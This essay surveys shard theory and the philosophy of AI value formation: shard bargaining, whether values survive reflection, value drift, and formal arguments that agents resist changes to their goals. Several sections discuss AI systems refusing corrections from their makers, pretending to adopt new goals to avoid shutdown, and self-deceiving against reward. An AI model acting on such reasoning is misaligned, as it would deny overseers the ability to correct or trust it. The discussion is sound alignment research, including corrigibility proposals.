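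### Coalitions that keep their members

Ngo calls his approach coalitional agency. He proposes that agents consist of smaller agents that cooperate and compete, which in turn consist of even smaller ones. He doubts that the smaller agents' values would merge into a weighted sum. If Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, a weighted sum of their values is either highest when one of them gets all the cake or the same however they divide it.

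A commenter objected that Alice and Bob might be happy with the last option. They could agree to give all the cake to whichever of them turned out to be cheaper to supply. Each would have an even chance of getting it, and there would be more cake. Ngo replied that this gives both a reason to lie about their costs and the loser a reason to break the deal.

He therefore expects the members to bargain over how to make decisions instead of over each outcome. The procedure should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by following it honestly. For example, when two children share a cake, one can cut it and the other can choose a piece. In a larger coalition, members might each control one kind of decision, vote, or choose another member to decide.

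Ngo would use separate procedures for beliefs, plans and values. A prediction market could combine the members' beliefs. Members could bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the resulting reward, which would discourage them from exaggerating the plan's worth. For values, he favours a random ballot, which picks one vote at random and follows it. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord had already proposed this for people who are unsure which moral theory is right.

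In the comet example, a random ballot can lead to compromise. If the diamond and staple sides each have half the votes, the result is equally likely to be 50 diamonds and no staples or 50 staples and no diamonds, so each side can expect 25 of what it wants. If both sides vote for specialising instead, each is certain of 40. But Ngo acknowledges that a side can also start by threatening to vote for something extreme, then demand concessions for giving it up.

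He calls this work vague and tentative, and some readers doubt the basic picture. One commented that the idea of a mind made of many agents is far more popular among computer scientists than among neuroscientists. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, which a researcher wrote under Ngo's supervision, suggests that inconsistent preferences may protect an agent from internal reward hacking, in which one part manipulates the signals that guide the rest. In that case, a complete compromise between its values could leave an agent worse off than continued conflict.

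### Shards too simple to negotiate

Most of these bargains need members that can foresee the results of a deal, which reflexes can't do. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo finds it plausible that large parts of an AI system, such as those corresponding to broad worldviews, could be aware of their situation, but less plausible that smaller parts could. Udell and LawrenceC disagree on a similar point about shards.

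A shard can influence a deal without designing it. The agent's general planning machinery could generate the deal, and each shard would only have to bid for or against it, as with any other plan. Similarly, a man signing up for a pension uses his general reasoning to understand the paperwork, and his fear of poverty only has to make signing attractive.

This answer limits which shards take part, because Turner defines the handshake as being among the shards that are active at the time. The human-approval shard in his story is weak and active mainly near people in the setting where training began. If the system rewrites itself alone on a server, that shard may have no influence on the result. The bargain would include only the values that happen to become active when the agent thinks about its own design.

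Training could also produce compromises without any proposals, at least between two shards that are often active together, because the same rewards adjust both.

### What would hold the shards to a deal

The shards of one agent have no court to enforce a deal between them, as two companies do when they sign a contract, so any deal has to hold even when one shard could do better by breaking it.

Repetition can help. Suppose a new batch of twenty comets arrives every year, and the diamond shard is always in a position to take them all. If it sticks to specialising, it gets 40 diamonds a year. If it breaks the deal, it gets 50 this year and, once cooperation has collapsed, 25 in every later year. With next year's diamonds worth a fraction $\delta$ of this year's, keeping the deal is at least as good when

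$$\frac{40}{1-\delta} \ge 50 + \frac{25\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which means that $\delta$ must be at least 0.4. Most agents that plan ahead would pass this test easily. But if there is only ever one batch, the diamond shard has nothing to lose by taking it all. The shards also have to respond to the prospect of lost cooperation, which simple ones may not do.

An AI system might be able to secure a compromise more firmly than any person can, by rewriting itself so that the old shards no longer exist separately and none of them can break the deal. Wei Dai has described a similar arrangement for two AI systems, which jointly build a successor while watching each other, then hand over all their resources to it. Ngo pointed out that this works only if the two systems can read the goals in the successor's code. Nobody can yet reliably read a neural network's goals.

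The rewriting also gives shards their best chance to break the compromise. Turner mentions the danger of an "internal coup", in which some shards suddenly push for a self-modification that gives them more power. He expects a reflective system to guard against this, for instance by limiting how strongly any shard can be active or by restoring an earlier version of itself if its values shift. The agent would need these safeguards in place before its most powerful shard had a reason to remove them.

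### When similar shards act as a bloc

Even a lasting deal may leave some values with very little. Wentworth raised this in discussing Turner's diamond story, arguing that a mixture of shards need not produce a mixture of behaviour. If a group of shards with similar preferences has enough of the total weight, it effectively controls what the agent does.

Suppose an agent has ten equally strong shards, six that favour slightly different kinds of shiny object and four that favour human welfare in different ways. Under majority voting, the six win every time. If all comets are equally useful for both purposes, maximising a weighted sum of the shards' values also uses every comet for shiny objects. A random ballot would give human welfare 40 per cent of the comets on average, and a Nash bargain would give it at least what it would get if bargaining failed. People could therefore get a large share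 of the future or none of it, depending on the rule.

Vetoes would protect minority shards, and Wentworth allowed that intelligent shards with vetoes would have to bargain. Turner doesn't expect shards to work that way. A veto also helps only if some shard has roughly the right value. If all the shards that favour human welfare make the same mistake about what it is, they will all approve the same bad plan.

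Wentworth also expects training to increase a shard's weight exponentially with the amount of information it gets right. If each extra bit doubles the weight, a shard with a two-bit advantage counts four times as much as another. In the comet example, a weighted sum stops protecting the staples at that ratio. Turner replied that he had not worked through this possibility, but that fewer shards might then be active at the handshake, and the final utility function might contain fewer of the agent's original values.

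## Which values survive when an agent reflects on them

A value's influence on everyday behavior isn't enough to predict whether it will survive reflection. A smoker's craving and a parent's love for her children both affect what they do every day, but reflection may lead the smoker to quit, while it rarely leads the parent to stop loving her children. If an agent's shards eventually settle their conflicts in a values handshake, a value that the agent has already rejected on reflection will get no share in the agreement.

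### How a diamond-seeker could reach stable values

Turner's diamond story is a detailed attempt to follow one shard until it becomes stable. He made up the details and expected many of them to be wrong. He chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values. He wanted a system that makes a lot of diamonds, which is a less demanding goal than maximising them.

The system first learns to predict images and text and to imitate people, some of whom are walking towards diamonds because they want them, so it has a concept of a diamond before it receives any reward. The trainers then reward it for approaching a diamond. They also replace the diamond with other things, such as a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalise the system for approaching those. Shininess no longer predicts reward well but diamonds do, so training should strengthen a response to diamonds in particular.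 Turner wants this to happen early, while the system knows nothing about its training and can't yet fake the values its trainers want.

Next, the system trains on more varied tasks, such as solving mazes and winning chess games, each of which ends with a diamond. A task may produce its own shard, such as one for solving mazes, but the diamond shard grows most and becomes active in most situations because only diamonds appear in every task. The trainers also offer gambles, such as a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five, and reward the system for gambling. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so the shard comes to favour plans with more diamonds over plans with fewer.

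The system then starts to model itself. Turner's example is a person who wants pretzels only when he is near a bag of them. If he forgets this when he imagines walking past the bag on his way out, he will wrongly predict that he leaves without eating any. A system that has to predict its own future must learn which situations activate which shards. Once it can do that, it can foresee that some changes in its values would lead to fewer diamonds, so it has a reason to avoid those changes. Finally, it stops making choices that defeat its own aims, and its values become stable.

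Turner leaves five questions open:

- Is shard theory broadly right about AI systems?
- How can trainers make sure that the system forms the concept of a diamond?
- How can they make sure that it forms a shard around that concept?
- How can the shard become general enough, and connect well enough with the system's model of itself, that other shards don't remove it?
- How can the shard survive a sudden change in how the system understands the world and itself?

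Researchers can study the second and third questions in existing systems, because both concern early training. The last two are harder to study now, since they concern a system that is already thinking about its own values.

### Loud values and quiet ones

Soares doubted that a diamond shard would survive reflection even if training produced one. He expected training to produce many other shards, such as ones for glittering things, for stones cut in a certain way, or for being near diamonds. Tasks hard enough to make the system intelligent would also reward it for understanding the world and using its memory well. The system's final values would then depend on how it resolved the conflicts among all these shards.

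Most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, but a person can drop a nuclear bomb that kills as many. Someone who notices this inconsistency in herself may resolve it by deciding to care as much about people who are far away as about those in front of her, or by deciding that she cares too much about those in front of her.

Soares's other example is a person who loves mocking a rival group but feels a little uneasy about it. We can't infer that the enjoyment will survive just because it is more noticeable. To apply the addition rule for bids, suppose the enjoyment has a weight of 5 and the unease a weight of 1 when he is at a party, but 0.5 and 2 when he is alone and thinking about what kind of person he wants to be. A friend who knows him only from parties would wrongly predict that the enjoyment will survive.

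A commenter on Soares's objection also treated reflection as a context like any other, and suggested that trainers could make the system reflect during training and reward it for concluding that it wants diamonds. This might work, but a system can reach the rewarded conclusion for many different reasons.

Turner replied with the example of an agent that makes most of its decisions by asking which option leads to more diamonds. If it considers adopting values that would lead it to make something else, it predicts that the plan will produce few diamonds. The diamond shard then bids against the plan, and the agent keeps its values. Turner agreed that shards can disappear, but he thought this happens mainly when they directly oppose other shards that are strong and active during reflection. Enjoying mockery directly opposes kindness, for example, while making diamonds conflicts with making staples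 only over materials, which the two sides can divide.

Turner still took the worry seriously. He claimed only that an agent whose diamond shard is already strong when its values settle will probably make lots of diamonds.

This is a good argument against the idea that an agent would knowingly give up what it most wants, but it helps less with the nuclear bomb example. The woman in that example is working out what her concern for people amounts to, not whether to keep it, and either answer could seem to her faithful to that concern. Turner handles unclear cases by saying that a shard responds most strongly to typical examples, so the system can make ordinary diamonds without ever settling what counts as one. But typical examples don't settle how much distance matters, because people disagree about that even though they agree on what a typical person is.

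Another commenter asked whether people stop having children as they become more intelligent and powerful, as Soares's argument seemed to imply. Someone replied that people with more education and income do tend to have fewer children, and that a population which stays below replacement, about 2.1 children per woman, eventually dies out. The first commenter answered that some people still choose large families even though they have access to contraception and good careers. The case shows that a widespread value can have less influence on what people do when they have more options. But it is weak evidence about reflection, because a couple may keep putting off a second child until they can afford a bigger flat without ever deciding that they want the child less.

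### The values that do the reflecting

A third view, from another commenter, is that an agent's final values will mostly extend the one or few shards most closely tied to its reflective thinking. The commenter feels an urge to eat ice cream on seeing it but doesn't believe that eating it is valuable in itself, and so, on reflection, treats the urge as a fact to plan around. In an AI system, the shards tied to planning might be ones for doing science or gaining power, while the safe habits that its makers wanted might be more like the urge for ice cream.

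Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) makes a similar distinction. It describes one addict who wants a drug but also wants to be rid of that desire, and another who is happy to want it. Both take the drug, but Frankfurt holds that the first does so against his own will, because he identifies with his wish to stop. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires wins. An agent whose shards only influence which actions it takes is a wanton. Once it reflects, it can also have desires about which shards to keep.

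Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about desires is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority. This is a serious problem for Frankfurt's account of what a person really wants. It matters less for predicting what an agent will do, because a shard can determine which others survive even if it has no special authority. But if Watson is correct, the shards that survive may simply be the ones that are good at producing thoughts about values, whether or not they are good values.

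Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) discusses Huck's conflict over helping Jim escape from slavery in Mark Twain's novel. When Huck reflects on what he is doing, he judges it by the morality he grew up with and concludes that he is stealing from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in, finds that he can't do it, and blames himself for being weak. If Huck had been able to edit his own values, he would have removed his sympathy for Jim, which would have made his values more coherent but made him a much worse person.

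Reflection may also favour values that are easy to put into words. Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home. Students who first had to write down why they liked or disliked each poster were more likely than the others to pick a humorous one over an impressionist painting, and a few weeks later they were less happy with their choice. It is probably easier to explain why a joke is funny than why a painting is beautiful. Choosing a poster matters much less than choosing one's values, but an agent that has to explain each value to itself could make the same kind of mistake.

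One objection to this pessimism is that reflection might mostly remove values that nobody would miss. People who reflect often want to lose their craving for sugar, but rarely their concern for others. One reply is that an agent may behave well only because many shards restrain one another, so losing even an unimportant one could make its behaviour worse. Another is that shards which plan ahead and protect themselves will tend to gain influence, and these may be the less kind ones. The person who gave both replies called them handwavy and put little credence in them. Another observation from the same discussion, that more intelligent people seem to be neither more nor less compassionate than others, doesn't favour either side.

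### Whether reflection has one endpoint

Philosophers often describe the goal of moral reflection as reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's general principles agree with her judgements about particular cases. She reaches it by adjusting each to fit the other. If every route from the same starting values led to the same equilibrium, Soares's worry would be much weaker, because it wouldn't matter how an agent resolved each conflict.

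*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) studies reflection with simulated agents. Each case in the model is a list of yes-or-no features. A rule consists of one central case and a tolerance, which is the maximum number of features on which another case can differ and still fall under the rule. When an agent's intuition about a case conflicts with its rule, it can drop the intuition, change the tolerance, move the central case or postpone the decision.

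Suppose a woman's rule about which beings matter morally uses four features: feeling pain, wanting things, using language and being human. Her central case has all four, and the rule includes any being that differs from it in at most one. Then she considers a dog, which feels pain and wants things but doesn't talk and isn't human. Her rule excludes the dog, but she intuitively feels that it matters. She has not yet thought about newborn babies, or about a talking robot that wants things but feels no pain.

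| Her response to the dog | Dog | Newborn | Talking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the intuition | no | yes | no |
| Allows two differences | yes | yes | yes |
| Makes a non-human speaker the central case | yes | no | yes |
| Makes a human without language the central case | yes | yes | no |

In the last two rows the central being also feels pain and wants things, and she still allows only one difference. All four responses remove the conflict, but they lead to four different views about who matters. By Baumgaertner and Lassiter's count, a model with $n$ features has

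$$(n-1)\,2^n$$

possible equilibria besides accepting everything or rejecting everything. That is 48 for four features and 128 for five.

In simulations of ten-agent groups, a group whose agents started with different rules usually reached almost ten different equilibria. Agents that started with the same rule still diverged, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each conflict between an intuition and the rule gave them another chance to choose differently. They came close to agreement only when they also considered the cases in the same order, handled conflicts in the same way and agreed on which features were most important.

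Baumgaertner and Lassiter built their model so that every agent would reach some equilibrium, and they argue that real people would find agreement even harder. But they guaranteed equilibrium by not letting agents reverse earlier judgements, which probably makes the order of cases matter more than it does for people. They acknowledge that this guarantee may make it harder for the agents to agree. The agents also never talked to one another. The simulations therefore show that identical starting rules and intuitions don't guarantee the same result, but not how often real reflection diverges. Two copies of an AI system could begin with the same values and end up with different ones because they thought about dogs and newborns in a different order.

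This is awkward for anyone who thinks the right values are simply the ones reflection would lead to. Carlsmith asks what kind of inquiry reflection would be if its endpoint makes its answer true. An explorer can draw a bad map of an island because the island is there whether or not she maps it. But the woman in the example can't check her view of newborns against the endpoint of her reflection, because what she decides about the dog helps determine that endpoint.

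Experiments on language models only partly test any of this. In Chiu and colleagues' dilemmas, more reasoning before an answer barely changed how models ranked their values. Keenan Samway and colleagues, in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), gave models more than 600 versions of the trolley problem. The models tended to appeal to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. A model that drew up principles from its own explanations might therefore start with different principles depending on whether it gave those explanations before or after answering. But in both experiments the models were reasoning about dilemmas, not about whether to keep their own values, and their conclusions didn't change the models themselves.

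### Arguments that undermine a value

An agent might also change its values because of a bad argument, as Wei Dai feared. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine one family of arguments that could have this effect. The premises of an evolutionary debunking argument are that natural selection shaped some value and that natural selection doesn't track moral truth, and the conclusion is that the value is unjustified.

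Hearing a debunking argument against one of your values is like finding out that someone once gave you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Your belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Philosophers have used debunking arguments against selfishness, retribution and the preference for humans over other animals, and some have used them against morality as a whole.

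Philosophers disagree about whether these arguments work, but even a flawed argument could change an AI system's values. If that happened after the system's release, its developers would have tested values it no longer had. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent such a change by removing the arguments from the training data, because the premises are scattered across a huge amount of text and a capable system could work out the rest.

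Training a system to accept only good debunking arguments is risky too. The system might learn to reject the preference for humans as a tribal bias, and then reject special concern for friends and family because that concern has a similar origin. It might also seek out arguments against values that are hard to satisfy, as a student who hates revising might look for proof that exams are meaningless. Even if each change seemed reasonable, a long series of them could take the system far from its original values.

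Shard theory seems to make the problem worse. If all of an agent's values grew out of reinforcement, and reinforcement doesn't track moral truth either, the agent could debunk all of them at once. Dale and Saad raise a similar concern, that an AI system will know that fallible humans shaped its values.

Finding out where a value came from doesn't always weaken it. A mother who reads that hormones helped her bond with her baby doesn't love the baby any less, because her love never depended on a belief that it was justified. Likewise, an argument that juice has no moral importance doesn't weaken the juice shard, because the shard responds to predicted juice and the argument doesn't change the prediction. Debunking arguments are more dangerous to an agent that also wants its values to be justified. Language models may well have learned this desire from the philosophy in their training data.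 The damage a bad argument could do would then depend on how strong the desire was relative to the agent's other values.

Dale and Saad think developers should prefer systems that respond too little to debunking arguments over systems that respond too much. A good response to such an argument wouldn't make a dangerous system safe, but a bad response could make almost any powerful system dangerous. However, this policy can also preserve bad values. A slave trader who distrusted every clever argument against his values would have gone on trading slaves. The policy is therefore sensible only if people can correct the system's mistakes later.

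They also suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. In their illustration, three copies of the language model GPT-4 take the parts of a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. They read fabricated evidence that debunks the belief that early death is bad, then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. If the rule is unanimity, one vote against saves the person. Dale and Saad propose this as a test and don't report any results.

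The parliament resembles a committee of shards in which each member has a veto, but its members can reason separately. Shards that share a world model would probably all accept the same false premise. The parliament is of little use where doing nothing is dangerous, as it is for a car on a motorway.

### When a value loses its object

An agent can lose a value by learning that the world isn't as it thought, even if it meets no argument against that value. In his fifth question, Turner imagines a system that believes it is a robot and then realises that it is running on many computers in a server farm. One of its shards favours being near diamonds, but it is no longer clear whether this means diamonds near the robot's body, its cameras or one of the computers. The system's old world model represented it as a single thing, so its past gives it no basis for choosing between these.

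Peter de Blanc called this kind of problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). One solution is to give each situation in the new world model the probability-weighted average value of the old situations it might correspond to, much as Ruthenis's voter worked out what a boom was worth to her two friends. Suppose the system assigns a 60 per cent chance to "near me" having meant near the robot's body and a 40 per cent chance to it having meant near the closest computer. If being near a diamond used to be worth 1, a diamond beside the body is now worth 0.6 and one beside the computer 0.4. Unlike the voter, who could check her probabilities against employment figures, the system has no facts to check its percentages against, because before the discovery "near me" had never meant one of these rather than the other.

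Some values should survive changes in an agent's picture of the world better than others. A commenter argued that a system that knows a diamond's hardness, crystal structure and price could find diamonds in almost any new picture of the world. Values that refer to the agent itself, or to something it stops believing in, are more fragile.

For example, a woman who has tried all her life to please God may lose her faith. She might stop praying but stay kind to her neighbours, stop both, or keep going to church because she likes the singing. Shard theory suggests that her kindness will probably outlast her faith if her neighbours' gratitude has also reinforced it over the years. A habit that came only from wanting to please God will probably fade.

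### One good shard among a thousand

Suppose training gives a system a thousand shards, and one of them happens to be exactly the concern for people that its makers wanted. There is still a good chance that this shard won't last if the system repeatedly redesigns itself or builds successors.

Each successor would inherit some values and acquire new ones. Values such as building tools and gaining power are useful in almost any environment, so they would tend to reappear even in a successor that didn't inherit them. Once the system was powerful enough, nothing outside it would push it back towards caring about people. If that concern had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each redesign, it would have about a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty. At 99 per cent per redesign, the chance would be 82 per cent.

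The concern for people might also be too weak to affect the redesign. Some of a person's shards, such as the wish to avoid death, are far stronger than others, such as an impulse to eat cake. If an agent has a thousand shards, and the second-strongest has half the strength of the strongest, the third-strongest has a third, and so on, then the top ten have 39 per cent of the total and the five-hundredth has less than 0.03 per cent.

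The system's concern for people might be inactive while it designs its successor, like the human-approval shard in Turner's story. Someone who values fun may still leave it out of an essay on moral philosophy because she has to justify every sentence. This omission does little harm while she is also making thousands of unrelated choices, since she can have fun at other times, but it could do a great deal of harm if the essay decided the future.

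A critic objected that even huge decisions can be easy, since anyone asked by a godlike being whether to destroy the world could correctly say no. That answer is easy because it leaves every other option open. It would be much harder to approve a permanent law that humans must always exist, with a written definition of "human" that could never change.

Udell considered this another version of the law school problem, although here an agent can lose its values without any further training. The student foresaw what law school would do to her and turned it down. A reflective agent might also notice that its concern for people was fading and stop the change, but it would have to see the change as a loss. People once thought slavery was just, and they now regard giving up that belief as moral progress. An agent that cared less about people after each redesign might regard its own history as moral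 progress too.

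## Why an agent might protect its values from change

An agent that regards a change in its values as a loss has a reason to prevent it, whether the change would come from redesigning itself, from new experiences or from its makers. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would have this reason to protect their values, including systems with harmless goals. If so, people have limited time to correct a system's values before it starts to resist.

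### The argument premise by premise

Omohundro's usual example is a robot that wants to win as many games of chess as possible. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he imagines someone trying to make it value checkers as well. The robot resists, because a robot that liked both games would play less chess. It protects its goal only because doing so leads to more chess, not because preserving the goal is part of the goal itself.

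The argument has four premises:

- An agent acts on whatever values it has at the time.
- It can foresee this, so it expects that new values would change what it does later.
- It judges the resulting future by the values it has now.
- By those values, the future in which it keeps them is usually better, because it will go on working towards the same things.

It follows that the agent will usually try to keep its values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that this applies only to final goals, meaning things an agent wants for their own sake. A woman travelling to see her sister will take a bus if the trains are on strike, but she won't visit a stranger instead just because the stranger lives nearer. Bostrom also thinks keeping its goals may matter more to a software agent than survival. If it can copy itself, it loses little when one copy stops running,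 as long as the others have the same goals.

An agent also has to know what its values are before it can protect them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro predicts that self-improving systems will state their goals explicitly, so that later modifications don't turn a system that loves books into one that burns them. An agent made of shards would find this harder than the chess robot would, because some of its values may exist only as habits of choice.

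*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes this argument. If the chess robot drops chess for checkers at noon, it did everything chess required before noon and has no chess goal to neglect afterward. The paper concludes that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational. One could reply that the robot decides to switch while it still wants to win at chess, and can foresee that it will win fewer chess games if it switches. But the paper's claim is about what rationality requires, and it doesn't predict what any particular agent will do. Predicting that requires knowing how the agent compares its possible futures.

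### Three kinds of agent

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument. In the paper's model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other sets the agent's utility function for the next step. Each step is worth between 0 and 1. Later steps count for less, because the value of a step $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

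They compare three kinds of agent, which differ in how they evaluate the future.

| Agent | Values it uses to judge the future | Behaviour it expects from itself | Attitude to changing its values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have then | Either present or changed | Seeks easily satisfied values |
| Ignorant | Those it has now | The same as now | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Those it has now | Whatever its new values would produce | Avoids harmful changes |

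In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent's games are worth an average of 0.6 per step, carrying on as before gives a total of 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6.

The hedonistic agent expects to score 1 at every step after the change, for a total value of 10, so it makes the change. From then on it only has to stop anyone from changing it back. The ignorant agent assumes that it will play equally well with either utility function, so it expects 6 both ways and might make the change by accident. The realistic agent foresees that it would stop trying to win. If its later games were worth only 0.1 per step by its current utility function, making the change would be worth 1.5 in total, with 0.6 from the current step and 0.9 from all later ones. That is less than the 6 it expects without the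 change, so it leaves its utility function alone.

In symbols, the realistic agent values an action $a$ at

$$Q_t(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi'} \mid a\right],$$

where $u_t$ is its present utility function, $\pi'$ is the way it will behave after the action, and $V_t^{\pi'}$ is the value of that behaviour by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, it will only turn itself into agents that also choose optimally by its original utility function. It may still make harmless changes, such as running its calculations faster. An earlier proof by Bill Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), covered agents that modify themselves only for a definite gain. The newer one also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

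Only the realistic agent protects its goals, and only if it cares about the future. With a $\gamma$ of 0, it would score both options at 0.6 and have no reason to prefer either. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) likewise notes that short-sightedness removes the incentive to preserve goals.

The proof also assumes that the agent knows how each modification would affect it, and covers only changes the agent makes to itself. But the same calculation gives the agent a reason to resist changes by others. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if designers get the original utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it.

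An agent made of shards probably starts out like the ignorant agent, because its world model doesn't yet include itself. If its shards steer it toward things like juice and not toward reward, it should come to resemble the realistic agent once it can predict its own choices, as the system in Turner's diamond story does. Language models have sometimes acted to stop training from changing their values, so the argument is relevant to existing systems.

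### Several shards and one update

The agents in Everitt's model have one utility function at a time, but in an agent with several shards, a change that is bad for one shard may be good for another. The simplest way to extend the argument is to have each shard score the predicted results of the change and add up the scores, as with any other plan.

Suppose an agent gives diamonds a weight of 0.7 and games a weight of 0.3, and its makers propose an update that would make it pursue both about equally.

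| Option | Diamonds | Games | Score by present weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep present values | 100 | 10 | 73 |
| Accept the update | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Accept an update that also raises all output by 40% | 84 | 84 | 84 |

The agent refuses the plain update because the diamond shard opposes it by 0.7 × 40 = 28 points, while the games shard favours it by only 0.3 × 50 = 15. The agent will accept the change in its values only if the update also raises its output by more than about 22 per cent. *Corrigibility Transformation* mentions that an agent might want an update that affects both its goal and its capabilities.

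Developers can get the agent to accept a correction by combining it with an upgrade only as long as the agent can't separate the two. If it could, it would do better still by taking the upgrade without the correction, since 140 diamonds and 14 games would score 102.2.

Suppose the makers force the plain update through and it leaves the two weights equal. The agent then scores its old way of life at 55 and its new one at 60, so it would refuse to change back. Such an agent protects whatever values it has now, however it came to have them. This helps the makers if they correct a value in time, but hurts them if someone else changes it afterwards, because the agent would protect that change too.

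### How Alice came to change her mind

Turner describes how one attachment can change a person's values without her other values preventing it. Alice, an atheist, starts dating Rick, who is religious. Their time together reinforces new shards in her, which favour making Rick happy and getting him to like her. Her world model predicts that he would be happier if she converted, so these shards favour plans in which she converts. But if she openly considered converting to please him, her other values would oppose it.

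Instead, she thinks of other reasons to go to church with Rick. It would be respectful, it might be interesting, and she can always leave if she notices it changing her mind. She goes, Rick is pleased, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led her to go. Over time she develops a religious shard and converts.

Turner calls this value drift because reinforcement has substantially changed the relative influence of the shards active in her everyday life. It is less clear whether the change went against her earlier values, since her attachment to Rick favoured it but her atheism did not.

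A reader objected that if all of Alice's shards use the same world model, her atheist shard should foresee the conversion as easily as the shards that care about Rick. Turner suggested that some planning happens outside awareness, where not every shard can access the predictions, but he wasn't sure. Another reader thought that no shard had to plan the conversion. In this reader's account, Alice's mind produces fragments of plans and keeps those that fit well enough with all her existing values, and together these fragments lead her to convert.

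This second explanation is simpler and also worse for an agent trying to protect its values. Alice could check every step honestly and still end up with values she would have rejected at the start, because by her tenth visit to church, the values she uses to check the next step have already begun to change.

Turner also proposes a way for an agent to keep its values when it can't avoid the reward. He imagines a villain who ties a man to a chair and stimulates his reward circuits to turn him into an addict. If the victim could convince himself that he was saving a puppy's life, the reward would strengthen his altruism instead, because it can strengthen only the thoughts he is having at the time. Turner thinks people probably can't do this, but an AI system might be able to. One objection is that the agent has to deceive itself whenever the reward arrives. It might manage this for rare and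 predictable rewards, but an agent that deceived itself all day would be useless.

### Shards that miss the decision

An agent that correctly foresees a change still judges it only by the shards that are active at the time. Suppose the makers propose the plain update while the agent is absorbed in a game and its diamond shard is half as active as usual, so that diamonds have a weight of 0.35 and games still have 0.3. Keeping its values scores 38 and the update scores 39, so the agent accepts a permanent change that it would have refused an hour earlier.

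An agent that understood this about itself could refuse to make such decisions while playing, as some people refuse to sign anything on the day they first see it. But it would have to adopt this rule before it starts playing, and a shard that is rarely active may not influence the rule either.

### Wanting values one does not have

People sometimes seek out new values. Bostrom mentions somebody who decides to have a child and expects to love the child for its own sake, even though she may not particularly like children yet.

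The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argues that people can't know what being a parent will be like for them until they become one, and that it may also change what they care about. They therefore can't work out in advance how good the result would be, but in Paul's view they can still choose to have a child because they want to discover who they would become. An AI system with a strong curiosity shard might accept a change in its values for much the same reason.

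Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people trying to acquire a value they only partly understand. For example, a student may take a music class because she hopes to learn to love classical music. If she judged the class only by what she enjoys now, she might well stay at home. Callard thinks the value the student is working towards already gives her a reason to go, although she can't yet fully appreciate it.

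A defender of Omohundro could answer that wanting to love music is one of the student's present values. Bostrom allows for this, since he says an agent may have final goals about its own goals. But this answer weakens the conclusion, because an agent will then protect its values only if they don't include a wish for new ones. We would have to know quite a lot about an agent's values to predict whether it will resist change.

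### Giving up a goal to win trust

An agent may also change its goals because of how others will treat it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a system that cares only about making paperclips and realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would have no reason to believe it, because it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips.

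Say the system has a 10 per cent chance of staying on if it keeps its goal, and would make 1,000 paperclips if it did stay on. If it changes its goal, it has a 90 per cent chance of staying on but would make only 500. It can expect 100 paperclips without the change and 450 with it, so the change serves its original goal better. Omohundro similarly suggests that a defeated military system would accept new goals that preserved some of its old ones if the alternative was destruction. In both examples the agent still judges the change by its present values, but keeping those values is no longer the best way to serve them.

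According to Miller and colleagues, three conditions account for most cases in which an agent would choose to change its own goals. The agent must expect the change to serve its old goals better, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see its goals at least partly. An agent far more powerful than everyone else has no reason to make concessions. An agent with a few strong rivals would probably change its goals somewhat. If competition were so fierce that doing slightly worse than its rivals meant destruction, an agent might give up almost everything it originally wanted.

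An AI system therefore has the most reason to accept changes while people can still turn it off. But as long as people can't read its goals, it might do just as well by pretending to change. Even a sincere change might not last. In the story, the reformed system searches itself for a hidden mechanism that its earlier self might have installed to bring the old goal back.

### An agent that values correction

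An agent would have less reason to resist changes to its values if it valued being corrected. A trainee pilot may want her instructor to point out her bad habits, even ones she is fond of, because she cares more about flying well. In the example with diamonds and games, the plain update scores 13 points less than keeping the agent's present values. A shard that favoured accepting corrections from the agent's makers could tip the choice towards the update if it added more than 13 points.

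However, the difference grows with the agent's power. If the agent could produce ten times as much of everything, the update would fall 130 points short, and a correction shard that was strong enough before might be far too weak.

*Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a goal that avoids this problem. The designers first add a yes-or-no choice to each of the agent's actions, which lets it reject any update without penalty. They then give it the reward it would have received for rejecting the update, whichever it chooses, plus a small bonus if it accepts. In the example, the reward is 73 for rejecting and 73 plus the bonus for accepting. The agent accepts however powerful it is, because the reward for accepting rises along with the reward for rejecting. It also has no reason to use resources to block updates in other ways, since it can already reject them without penalty.

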